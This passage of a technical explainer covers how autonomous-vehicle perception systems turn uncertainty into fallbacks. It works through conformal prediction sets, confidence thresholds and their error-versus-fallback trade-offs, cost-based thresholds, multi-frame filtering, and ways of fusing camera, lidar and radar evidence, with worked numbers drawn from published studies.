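Suppose a developer wants the set to miss the true class at most 10% of the time and has 99 labelled images not used in training. For each image, the developer computes a strangeness score, here 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the 90th score is 0.8, the set for a new image includes every class with a score of at most 0.8, or a probability of at least 0.2. The classifier gave the woman behind the van probabilities of 0.62 for pedestrian, 0.23 for cyclist and 0.15 for background, so her set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. The planner can treat that set as "vulnerable road user"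 and slow down. If the set also included background, the software would have a reason to check another sensor.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new image is of the same kind as the 99, its own score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 0.9. In general,

$$P(Y \in \Gamma) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error rate. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good. A poor one simply produces larger sets.

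"Of the same kind" means here that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, so every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This holds if someone shuffles one pool of images and sets some aside, but not during a drive, because each frame resembles the one before and dusk follows afternoon.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, measured the error rate when the assumption fails. They used the German traffic signs, and their strangeness score counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours in the training data had a different label. They set $\varepsilon$ at 0.017, the smallest value at which no validation image had more than one class in its set. On frames drawn at random, the set left out the true sign 1.7% of the time, which matches $\varepsilon$. On whole video sequences, in which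 the car approaches a sign over 30 frames, it left out the true sign 5.6% of the time. The random frames seem to have come from the same videos as the training frames, so many would have had near-copies in the training data. The 5.6% is probably closer to the error rate on a new road.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If the sets omit the correct label for 54 of 900 vehicles and 46 of 100 pedestrians, the overall error rate is the promised 10%, but the rate for pedestrians is 46%. Developers can get a guarantee for each class by calibrating the classes separately, if they have enough labelled examples of the rare ones. Error rates can also differ between small and large boxes, which developers can likewise calibrate separately.

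A set with several classes can trigger a fallback, and Boursinos and Koutsoukos used such sets to request another camera frame. Their system accepted a sign only after several consecutive frames had produced the same single class. Each step took about a millisecond on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Requiring more frames in a row lowered the error rate at most settings but delayed the decision, and with $\varepsilon$ below 0.003 the system never reached one. Five matching frames at 30 frames a second take a sixth of a second, which is acceptable for a speed-limit sign but would use up most of the time the car has to respond to the woman in the road.

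## Choosing the threshold that triggers a fallback

Even with a calibrated confidence score, the developer still has to decide how low the score may fall before the vehicle stops acting on the prediction. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more driving that was going well, so a developer comparing two thresholds has to count both effects.

### Four outcomes and two rates

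Henne and colleagues call a prediction "certain" if its confidence is above the threshold and "uncertain" if it is below. Either kind of prediction can be correct or incorrect.

| | Certain: the vehicle drives on | Uncertain: the vehicle falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | Normal driving | Needless fallback |
| Incorrect prediction | Confident error | Caught error |

They summarise the outcomes with two rates. The remaining error rate (RER) is the share of all predictions that are confident errors, and the remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share that are both certain and correct:

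$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{\text{certain and incorrect}}{\text{all predictions}}, \qquad \mathrm{RAR} = \frac{\text{certain and correct}}{\text{all predictions}}$$

The remaining share of predictions, $1 - \mathrm{RER} - \mathrm{RAR}$, triggers a fallback. The RER means little without the RAR, because a classifier that gave every image a low confidence would have an RER of zero but the vehicle would never leave fallback.

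The 1,000 predictions that illustrated the expected calibration error also show the effect of the threshold. Of these, 600 had a confidence of 0.95 (540 correct), 300 had 0.75 (210 correct) and 100 had 0.55 (55 correct). With a threshold of 0.9, the RER is 6%, the RAR is 54% and the fallback rate is 40%. With a threshold of 0.7, the RER rises to 15%, the RAR rises to 75% and the fallback rate drops to 10%. At the lower threshold, the vehicle acts on 300 more predictions, of which 210 are correct and 90 are wrong.

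*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, uses newer names for the same four outcomes and adds two useful ratios, the share of errors that trigger a fallback and the share of fallbacks that are triggered by an error. At a threshold of 0.9, 135 of the example's 195 errors (69%) trigger a fallback, but only 135 of its 400 fallbacks (34%) are triggered by an error. At 0.7, only 23% of errors trigger a fallback, and 45% of fallbacks are triggered by an error.

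### The 2020 benchmark

Henne and colleagues used these rates to compare plain softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential networks. They tested them on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and the German traffic signs. Most results came from the six-layer network, but they used the larger VGG16 for learned confidence because the method worked considerably better there. They moved the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and plotted the RAR against the RER at every step.

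On CIFAR-10, a developer could cut the RER from almost 12% to 2% by accepting a drop in the RAR from about 88% to 75%. Out of every 100 predictions, the threshold would reject about 10 errors and 13 correct predictions, so the system would trigger the fallback for 23% of the images. The error rate among the predictions it still acts on would drop from 12% to 2.6%.

On the other two datasets, error could be reduced with less loss of RAR. On MNIST, the RER fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of RAR, although Henne and colleagues warn that such differences often reflect only a handful of images. On the traffic signs, the first reductions in error also lowered the RAR only slightly. No threshold brought the RER for softmax as low as the other methods reached. The highest threshold tested was 0.995, so any error with a softmax confidence above that would have remained at every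 setting.

A threshold that works well for one confidence method can work badly for another. Ensembles, dropout and softmax almost never gave a confidence below 0.3, even to wrong predictions, and a threshold of around 0.8 best separated their errors from their correct predictions. Learned confidence and evidential networks spread their scores over the whole range, so many thresholds were usable, but even a low one rejected some correct predictions. How well thresholding works also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, thresholding softmax confidence reduced the RER much less for VGG16 than for the six-layer network.

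The percentages from 2020 are for small, separate images with one thing to recognise in each. A street scene contains many objects over many frames, so those percentages are a poor guide to what a vehicle would achieve today.

### Why recalibration cannot improve the trade-off

With two classes, temperature scaling has the same effect on the fallback as moving the threshold. The same is true of any recalibration function $g$ that always maps a higher score to a higher score, because

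$$s > t \iff g(s) > g(t)$$

for any score $s$ and threshold $t$. The predictions that passed at $t$ are exactly those that now pass at $g(t)$, so every combination of RER and RAR that was available before is still available, and there are no new ones. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, rely on the same fact when they treat variance and standard deviation as interchangeable triggers. Recalibrating the CIFAR-10 scores in this way would still leave the developer paying 13 correct predictions for 10 caught errors.

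Recalibration lets the developer set the threshold from the consequences of an error. To improve the trade-off itself, a method has to change the order of the predictions' scores, so that errors fall below correct predictions they used to outrank. Averaging an ensemble or applying a correction that uses more than the score can do this. In the earlier example of 1,000 pedestrian boxes, every box had a confidence of 0.8, although 85% of the large boxes were correct and only 60% of the small ones. A single threshold could therefore only accept all the boxes or none, and accepting all of them gave an RER of 20% and an RAR of 80%. A correction that includes box size gives the large boxes 0.85 and the small ones 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 then accepts only the large boxes, for an RER of 12% and an RAR of 68%.

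### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a prediction is correct, $c_e$ the cost of acting on a wrong prediction and $c_f$ the cost of a fallback. If the vehicle continues, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_e$. If it falls back, the cost is $c_f$ whether the prediction was right or wrong, assuming for now that the fallback always prevents the harm. Continuing is cheaper when

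$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c_f}{c_e}.$$

A classifier that can decline to answer has what statisticians call a reject option. The confidence threshold for triggering a fallback depends only on the ratio of the loss from a needless fallback to the loss from a confident error. If these losses are 1 and 1,000, the threshold is 0.999.

At such a high threshold, a tiny calibration error has a large effect. Suppose the classifier reports a score just above the 0.999 threshold but is right only 99% of the time at that score. The vehicle continues, even though the expected loss from continuing is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, ten times the loss from falling back. If every prediction had this gap between score and accuracy, the expected calibration error would be about 0.009, which most developers would regard as excellent.

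The gap is also hard to detect. Among 1,000 test predictions with a confidence of 0.999, a calibrated classifier makes one error on average but could easily make none or three. The cost rule therefore puts the threshold where developers have the least evidence about calibration.

A fallback does not always prevent the harm from an error. If it prevents a share $q$ of the expected cost of an error, the threshold becomes $1 - c_f/(q\,c_e)$. With $q = 0.5$ and the same costs as before, the threshold drops from 0.999 to 0.998, because a less effective fallback is worth triggering only when an error is more likely.

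The same reasoning gives several thresholds when the vehicle has several responses. Assume that easing off the accelerator incurs a loss of 0.1 and prevents half the harm, while hard braking incurs a loss of 1 and prevents all of it. With $c_e = 1{,}000$, the vehicle should continue normally when confidence is above 0.9998, ease off between 0.9982 and 0.9998, and brake hard below 0.9982. If hard braking were the only fallback, the vehicle would drive at full speed at a confidence of 0.9995, even though easing off would have a lower expected loss.

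### Costs that differ by class and situation

One threshold for all classes assumes that all errors cost the same. In general, the vehicle should take the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost,

$$\sum_k p_k\, C(a, k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $C(a,k)$ the cost of taking action $a$ when the object belongs to that class.

The confidence threshold for a fallback should depend on the label, because some misclassifications are worse than others. Suppose the classifier gives an object a 0.97 probability of being a litter bin and 0.03 of being a pedestrian. If treating a pedestrian as a bin has a loss of 1,000, acting on the label has an expected loss of 30, so a fallback with a loss of 1 is better. If the probabilities are swapped, the possible mistake is treating a bin as a pedestrian. That causes an unnecessary slowdown, with a loss of perhaps 2, so acting on the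 "pedestrian" label has an expected loss of only 0.06 and is better than the fallback. Confidence is 0.97 in both cases, but minimising expected loss gives a threshold of 0.999 for "litter bin" and 0.5 for "pedestrian".

The harm from an error or a fallback also varies with the situation. In a car park at walking pace, the harm from an error might be 50 instead of 1,000, which lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.98. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, the harm from sudden braking might be 20 instead of 1, which also lowers the threshold to 0.98. A fixed threshold of 0.999 would trigger the fallback too often in both situations.

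Khokhar and colleagues compare the consequences of rejecting a prediction across different tasks. A classifier for traffic lights or signs can occasionally reject a prediction if it still recognises the light or sign correctly in time for the vehicle to brake or steer. A rejection by a pedestrian detector is likely to trigger immediate emergency braking, which they still consider preferable to a misclassification. In railway systems, several rejections in a row can lead to a safe state in which the equipment stops. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers need a fallback that keeps it flying.

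### Setting a budget instead

Few developers can defend a specific number for how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop needlessly. Developers can instead decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold accordingly. Weiss and Tonella choose the threshold so that it rejects only a small share, such as 1% or 10%, of the correct predictions on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. They ignore the incorrect predictions because those may not resemble the errors that occur in use.

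They tested this on four image datasets, including one of European traffic signs of uneven quality. The first three columns of figures below show their results for plain softmax confidence on the traffic signs, and the RER is calculated from those figures.

| Share of correct predictions the threshold may reject | Predictions accepted | Accuracy of accepted predictions | S-score | RER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
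| No threshold | 100% | 81% | – | 19% |
| 1% | 89% | 90% | 0.89 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 75% | 97% | 0.85 | 2.3% |

Weiss and Tonella propose the S-score, the harmonic mean of the share of predictions accepted and their accuracy, as a single measure of how well the classifier and its monitor work together. The score is higher at the 1% setting than at the 10% setting, even though the 1% setting lets through about four times as many errors. Weighting the two components equally is a judgement about how much errors and fallbacks matter, and it is a poor one for a vehicle, where an error is far worse than a fallback. Weiss and Tonella also define a version with adjustable weights.

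A threshold that meets its budget in good conditions may exceed it in bad ones. On distorted versions of the MNIST digits, the softmax classifier's accuracy was 74%. The 10% threshold, set on clean digits, accepted only 48% of its predictions, of which 96% were correct. This cut the RER from 26% to about 2%, but the threshold also rejected roughly 38% of the correct predictions, almost four times the budget. A vehicle with such a threshold could behave well in clear weather and then fall back every few moments in fog.

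No method of computing confidence performed best on every dataset and threshold. Ensembles did best overall, as they had in Henne and colleagues' study, while plain softmax often beat Monte Carlo dropout. The variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the overall prediction, made the threshold hard to set. With 20 passes it can only change in steps of 5 percentage points, so a developer may find no setting that rejects close to 1% of correct predictions.

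For object detectors, developers setting the budget must account for what happens to a rejected box. In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) study systems that delete uncertain detections. Deleting a false detection corrects an error, but deleting a correct one makes the system miss a real object. The researchers consider penalties for false and missed detections too difficult to define, so a developer chooses either the share of correct detections to keep or the share of false ones to remove. An optimiser then finds the threshold and the best relative weights for uncertainty in an object's class and in its position.

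When set to keep 95% of correct detections, their method removed 72% of the false ones on KITTI, a German driving dataset, and 38% on the more varied BDD100K. KITTI had only about 2 false detections for every 100 correct ones, so for every 1,000 correct detections, the system would lose about 50 to remove about 14 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false detection does over three and a half times as much harm as a missed object, and in a car the missed object is usually more harmful. BDD100K had about 31 false detections per 100 correct ones, so the same loss of 50 would remove about 118.

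Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a condition that makes this check explicit. Thresholding should not reduce the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and this requires

$$(1-i)\,(FD + CD + MD) \le m\,FD$$

where $i$ is the share of correct detections kept, $m$ the share of false detections removed, and $FD$, $CD$ and $MD$ are the numbers of false, correct and missed detections before thresholding. On KITTI, the 95% budget met their conditions only when they required a very close match between boxes, an overlap of 0.8, which turns many ordinary detections into false ones. A vehicle can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping an uncertain box and slowing down for it, so that low confidence triggers caution instead of making the object disappear.

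### From single frames to hours of driving

A false-alarm rate that is small on a test set can be too high on the road. At 10 frames a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour. If each frame has a 0.001 chance of a false trigger, the vehicle falls back needlessly 36 times an hour on average. With 20 objects in view and the same chance for each, the average is 720. Even the 1% false-alarm setting in Weiss and Tonella's tests would cause 360 false triggers an hour for a single object that the classifier always labels correctly.

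Developers can require several uncertain frames in a row before the vehicle reacts. If errors in different frames were independent, three consecutive false triggers would have a probability of $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about one false fallback in 28,000 hours. Waiting for two extra frames delays the fallback by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The filter can also miss real errors. If the confidence falls below the threshold in 63% of the frames that contain an error, and frames are again independent, only 25% of runs of three such frames trigger a fallback.

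Successive frames are far from independent. They show the same object from almost the same angle, in the same light and through the same dirty lens, and the same network processes them. Whatever lowered the confidence in one frame is therefore probably still present a tenth of a second later.

In a simple model of correlated errors, the overall chance of a false trigger is still 0.001 per frame, but after one false trigger the next frame has a 0.9 chance of another. The 36 false triggers an hour then arrive in about 3.6 episodes, each lasting 10 frames on average. Since 81% of episodes last at least three frames, the filter leaves 2.9 false fallbacks an hour. It removes only a fifth of the episodes, whereas if errors were independent it would leave almost no false fallbacks for years.

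Confident errors can persist across consecutive frames. If an unusual posture makes the classifier label a person as a post with a confidence of 0.99, the next ten frames will probably give the same label and a similar score. Waiting for more frames then adds no protection, because the confidence never drops below the threshold. Filtering over several frames helps against noise that changes from frame to frame, such as a brief reflection or a bounding box that jitters around a distant object. Developers can find out how much of the noise is of this kind by measuring how long false triggers last in recorded drives.

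### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the confidence over successive frames is 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.83. The vehicle would enter and leave fallback twice in half a second, tapping its brakes each time. Engineers prevent this switching with hysteresis, using one threshold to enter fallback and a higher one to leave it. If the vehicle enters fallback below 0.8 and leaves only above 0.9, the same sequence triggers a single fallback, which is still active at the last frame.

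It is also better to apply a filter when the vehicle leaves fallback than when it enters. If the vehicle reacts to the first uncertain frame but waits for ten confident ones before resuming, the filter adds no delay when the danger is real. However, this does not prevent false triggers, and it makes each resulting fallback last longer. With 36 isolated false triggers an hour and a minimum of one second in fallback, the vehicle is in fallback for at least 36 seconds of each hour, or 1% of the time. With a minimum of ten seconds, this rises to as much as six minutes, or 10%.

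How long the vehicle waits before ending a fallback should depend on the response. Passengers would hardly notice if the car gave more weight to another sensor for ten seconds, but braking for ten seconds would stop the car. A mild, reversible response can have a sensitive entry threshold and a slow exit, while a disruptive one needs stronger evidence before it starts.

### How many error-free samples support a claimed RER

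Once the developer has fixed the threshold, the claimed RER needs a test on new data. Suppose the test produces no confident errors at all. If the true RER is $r$ and the $n$ test predictions are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ samples without an error, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about $3/n$.

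To support an RER of 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 predictions without a confident error. A single error raises the number to about 4,700. Czarnecki's example requirement allows a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a pedestrian, and by the same rule a developer would need 3 billion error-free samples to support it. At 10 frames a second, with a pedestrian in every frame, that is 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, of continuous recording.

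Even these numbers are optimistic, because consecutive frames are not independent samples. The navtest test set, for example, has 12,146 frames from 136 recorded drives. If a system made no confident errors on it, treating each frame as independent would put the error rate below 0.025%. Counting each drive as one sample gives a more cautious conclusion, that fewer than about 2.2% of similar drives contain a confident error.

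The developer also has to choose the threshold before looking at the test data. Otherwise, with a few thousand predictions, the developer can often set it just above the highest-scoring error, which guarantees an RER of zero on that data. The next few thousand predictions may well include an error with a higher score.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a way to record such objections. Their report for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, provides templates for arguing that an autonomous system with machine-learning components is safe. Each claim comes with its "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it, which the developer must answer with further evidence. For the claim that the RER is below 0.1%, the defeaters would include repeated frames in the test set, a threshold chosen using the same data, and roads or weather that the test did not cover. The developer could not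 answer any of these by collecting more samples from the same roads.

### What happened when a planner's uncertainty triggered the fallback

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tested a threshold on an entire driving system. Their planner, Hydra-MDP, uses camera and lidar data to score 8,192 possible trajectories for the next four seconds, then picks the one with the highest score. To measure the planner's uncertainty, they sampled 100 trajectories, grouped them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and added up the scores in each group. They called the entropy of the five totals cluster entropy and set the threshold at about 0.8, half the maximum of $\ln 5$ (1.61). Values above the threshold count as a warning because higher entropy means more uncertainty.

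A frame counted as a failure if the chosen trajectory scored zero overall, for example because it led to a collision that was the vehicle's fault. Failures made up 15.6% of the navtest frames. Cluster entropy caught 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly, the best result of the four uncertainty measures compared.

The number of correct alarms can be calculated from these percentages. Of every 1,000 frames, 156 are failures, and the monitor catches 98 of them. It classifies 736 frames correctly, so 638 of these are successes for which it raises no alarm. The other 206 of the 844 successes trigger false alarms. The monitor therefore raises 304 alarms, of which 98, or about one in three, are correct. It misses 58 failures, giving an RER of 5.8%.

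A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 84.4% of frames correctly, a higher accuracy than cluster entropy achieves. Accuracy is therefore misleading when failures are rare and serious. If the fallback prevents each failure it catches, the alarms are worthwhile when a failure does more than $304/98$, or 3.1, times as much harm as a fallback. Even then, passengers might not accept a fallback on 30% of frames.

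The supplement to *Centaur* gives results at other thresholds for semantic entropy, a similar measure that groups trajectories by their predicted scores instead of by direction. The last two columns are derived from the published figures.

| Entropy threshold | Failures caught | Frames flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10.9% | 5% | 32% |
| 1.1 | 41.7% | 24% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 32% | 31% |
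| 0.5 | 73.3% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 46% | 26% |

Changing the threshold changed the number of alarms by a factor of nine but hardly affected how often they were right. At every setting, alarms were right about twice as often as frames picked at random, which would be right 15.6% of the time. Even the lowest threshold missed a quarter of the failures. In those cases, the planner was wrong but fairly sure of its direction.

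Sima and colleagues then connected the monitors to a fallback layer. When a monitor flagged a frame, the layer replaced the planned trajectory with the closest of 20 stock trajectories that had scored well on average. With cluster entropy as the trigger, the scores rose from 98.4 to 99.7 for avoiding at-fault collisions and from 97.8 to 99.5 for staying within the drivable area. Progress along the route fell from 86.5 to 8.2, and it was below 15 with all four measures. The overall score fell from 90.3 to 64.2. Sima and colleagues attribute the drop in progress to the conservative stock trajectories.

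That explanation does not fit a trigger rate of about 30%. Each frame's progress score is at most 100, so the flagged frames could have contributed at most 30 points to the original average of 86.5. Even if the vehicle had stood still in all of them, the average should have been at least 56. The supplement confirms that the fallback layer ran only on flagged frames. It refers to the failure-detection experiment for the settings but gives no trigger rate for the fallback runs. Semantic entropy flagged 46% of frames at its lowest threshold, and even that rate would have left an average of at least 40, compared with the 10.4 reported for that measure.

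The fallback runs also seem to have used different settings from the failure-detection tests. Sima and colleagues write that cluster entropy triggered the fallback most often, yet the failure-detection figures imply that it flagged fewer frames than semantic entropy, 30% against 32%. The fallback runs may have used much stricter thresholds, or the layer may have acted on far more frames than the description suggests. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the drop in progress is evidence that overusing a cautious fallback can immobilise a vehicle, but it doesn't show how much progress a vehicle would lose by falling back on 30% of frames.

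Sima and colleagues prefer to keep the planner in control and adjust its weights slightly while driving, in the direction that would have reduced cluster entropy over the previous four frames. With this adjustment, progress was 85.9, the overall score was 92.6, and the collision score was 99.5, almost as high as with the fallback layer. All these tests scored four-second plans against recorded drives, so the vehicle's earlier decisions did not affect the situations it faced later. The adjustment also has no effect on some confident mistakes. In one example, the planner strongly favoured a bad trajectory from the start, and reducing the entropy did not change its choice.

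## Weighting and switching between parallel perception paths

The mildest fallback is to give more weight to a different sensor. This helps only if that sensor's perception path has better information about the same object at that moment, and if the software can identify which path is more reliable.

### What each sensor measures and when it degrades

In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove a test car for 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, and also recorded sensor data in a fog chamber. The car carried cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which lights the scene with laser flashes and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance is due to return.

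| Sensor | What it measures | When it degrades |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in fine detail, but distance only by inference | Darkness, low sun, fog, rain and snow |
| Lidar | Distance to each point that reflects a laser pulse | Fog, rain and snow, but hardly at all in darkness |
| Radar | Distance and speed of approach | Hardly at all in fog or darkness, but its sense of direction is always coarse |

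When fog cut visibility below 50 metres, the lidar's range fell from 100 metres or more in clear air to about 25 metres, too short to detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van 30 metres ahead. The radar had an angular resolution of only 1 degree, which is half a metre sideways at 30 metres and 1.7 metres at 100 metres. At the longer distance, that may be too coarse to tell whether a person is on the pavement or in the lane.

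Darkness degrades camera images but not lidar measurements, so it makes sense to shift weight to the lidar at night. Rain and snow are harder to handle because the particles scatter light back into both sensors.

### Weighting positions and speeds

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weighted average gives each measurement a weight equal to the inverse of its variance:

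$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the measurement from sensor $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation, the typical size of its error. Say the lidar measures 30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the camera estimates 32 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The weights are 25 and 1, and the fused distance is 30.1 metres. A plain average would give 31 metres. The same formula applies to speed, where radar usually gets most of the weight because it measures speed directly.

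If the camera software wrongly reports a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, its weight rises to 100 and the fused distance becomes 31.6 metres, with a calculated standard deviation of 0.09 metres. The fused distance has moved away from the better sensor's measurement, while its calculated standard deviation has fallen. The formula for $\hat{\sigma}^2$ contains no measurements, so it gives the same small value whether or not the two sensors agree.

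Engineers therefore add a consistency check, which divides the gap between the measurements by the spread their standard deviations predict. If the camera reports its error correctly, the 2-metre gap is about two standard deviations, which is unusual but plausible. If the camera understates its error, the gap is nearly nine standard deviations, so at least one sensor's reported error must be wrong.

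*MambaFusion* (2026) applies inverse-variance weighting to the features that its neural network extracts from camera and lidar data. A small subnetwork also predicts reliability for each cell of a top-down map. Its inputs include lidar point density, the spread of the camera's depth estimates and the distance from the car.

### Adding up the evidence that an object is there

The presence of a pedestrian is a yes-or-no matter, so the rule for it multiplies odds. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, derive it from Bayes' rule. In logarithms, where the multiplication becomes a sum, it reads

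$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(a_i \mid \text{present})}{P(a_i \mid \text{absent})}$$

where $p$ is the fused probability, $\pi$ the prior probability before any sensor reports, and $a_i$ the score from path $i$. Each fraction in the sum is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the detector gives that score when a pedestrian is there than when nobody is. Venkatachalam and colleagues estimate it by running each detector on a small labelled sample and comparing two histograms of its scores. If 6% of pedestrians and 1% of empty places score about 0.7, a score of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 6. This step also calibrates the detectors, so two paths with quite different raw scales become comparable.

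With a prior of 0.5, the prior odds are 1 and do not affect the result. A calibrated probability of 0.90 from the lidar path means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian, and 0.05 from the camera path means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these gives fused odds of 9/19, or 0.47, which is a probability of 0.32.

Suppose training has made the camera's classifier overconfident, and it outputs 0.001 instead. The fused odds fall to 9/999 and the probability to 0.009, so the camera's score outweighs the lidar's. If developers recalibrate the camera on images taken in similar light and find that such scores should be 0.30, the odds become 9 × 0.43 = 3.9 and the fused probability is 0.79.

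With parallel paths, unlike with a single path, recalibration can improve the trade-off between caught errors and needless fallbacks, because the scale of each path's scores determines its weight relative to the others.

A fused pedestrian probability of 0.009 is dangerous mainly if the system applies a confidence threshold to it, because a threshold of 0.9 would accept "no pedestrian" at 0.991. With the earlier losses of 1,000 for an error and 1 for a fallback, continuing has an expected loss of 9, so a planner that minimises expected loss would still slow down.

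The prior can strongly affect the combined score. If only one in ten similar places contains a pedestrian, and each path reports 0.5 after taking that into account, then each path has raised the odds by a factor of nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. Together they raise the odds to 9:1, which gives a combined score of 0.9. Software that adds the two detectors' log-odds without subtracting the prior that both already include would give 0.5.

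When a path draws no box, that is also evidence, and its strength depends on the conditions. Suppose the camera path misses 20% of pedestrians at this distance in daylight and correctly draws nothing at 98% of empty places. A missing box then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, which lowers the fused value from the lidar's 0.90 to 0.65. At night the same camera might miss 90% of pedestrians, so the ratio would be 0.92 and the fused value would be 0.89. Software that gives a missing box the same weight in all conditions will override the lidar's detection when the camera is missing most pedestrians.

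### Two sensors that share one cause of error

The sum in the formula assumes that the paths' errors are independent, given whether a pedestrian is present. If both paths output a probability of 0.9 and the prior is 0.5, the fused odds are 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.99. But if a single cause, such as spray from a lorry, produces every error in both paths, the second output adds no information. The correct probability is then still 0.9, and the software has overestimated it by counting the same evidence twice.

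Partial sharing between paths is also quite harmful. For example, two paths might each misjudge 10% of 1,000 places with a pedestrian and 10% of 1,000 places without one.

| Share of each path's errors that comes from one common cause | Pedestrians that both paths miss | Probability of a pedestrian when both report one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Half | 53 of 1,000 | 0.94 |
| All | 100 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

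Testing each path separately would give the same 10% in all three rows, so developers have to run the paths on the same scenes and count how often they fail together.

Parallel perception paths can fail together for physical reasons, such as rain or a shared mount that has shifted, or because of how they were trained. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained five versions of a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a wing camera, starting each from different random weights. In some positions the five disagreed although the aircraft was in no danger, and in others they all agreed on a wrong estimate. Agreement among five networks of one design is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones.

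Paths can also depend on each other by design. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-lidar system that uses lidar distances to place each camera pixel in space. If the lidar returns are wrong, the system misplaces the camera features too.

Venkatachalam and colleagues argue that independence becomes more plausible once the formula accounts for local conditions. If fog lowers both scores and the software adjusts both for fog, the remaining variation in the scores may be unrelated. They assume that the estimated conditions capture all the dependence, which would be hard to demonstrate on the road. Their system also estimates the conditions from the camera image alone, so a camera fault can distort the estimate of how far to trust the camera.

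### Taking the most confident path, or averaging

A simpler design follows whichever path reports the highest confidence. Seshan (2020), then a tenth-grade student, compared this rule with two kinds of average on a 1:30 scale model car. The car followed a black line on a board two metres square. It had its own camera, and two fixed cameras watched from outside, as cameras on bridges or lamp posts might. Each camera's software computed a steering correction and a confidence equal to the size of the black patch it had identified as road. Every 0.4 seconds, each camera had a set probability of dropping out.

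Following the most confident camera made the car weave across the line even when few cameras failed. The three views never agreed exactly, so each change of leader gave the steering a jolt. The simple average steered inaccurately because poor views counted as much as good ones. Seshan's third rule was a confidence-weighted average,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i c_i r_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the correction from camera $i$ and $c_i$ its confidence. With it, the car stayed on course with each camera out up to 40% of the time. With the on-board camera alone, it could no longer navigate the track at 30%.

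Some of that gain comes from redundancy alone. If each of three cameras is out 40% of the time, independently of the others, all three are out together only 6.4% of the time. The failures were also easy to detect because a failed camera reported an error value. No camera in the test sent a wrong correction with high confidence, which is the case that makes fusion difficult. The weaving, however, does carry over to larger vehicles, since any rule that jumps between paths turns the difference between their outputs into a sudden step.

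### Keeping one confident path from being outvoted

Tian, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *UNO*, studied a rule called noisy-or. For each class $c$ it computes

$$I_c = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - p_i(c)\bigr)$$

where $p_i(c)$ is the probability from path $i$, and then divides by the sum over all classes. One path with a high probability for a class is enough to keep that class in play. The next table applies the rules to the worked case, with the lidar path fixed at 0.90 for a pedestrian. In the second and fourth rows, a path's confidence is the larger of its probabilities for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

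| Rule | Camera 0.05 | Camera 0.001 | Camera 0.30 | Camera 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, prior 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.009 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Most confident path | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Simple average | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Confidence-weighted average | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Noisy-or | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

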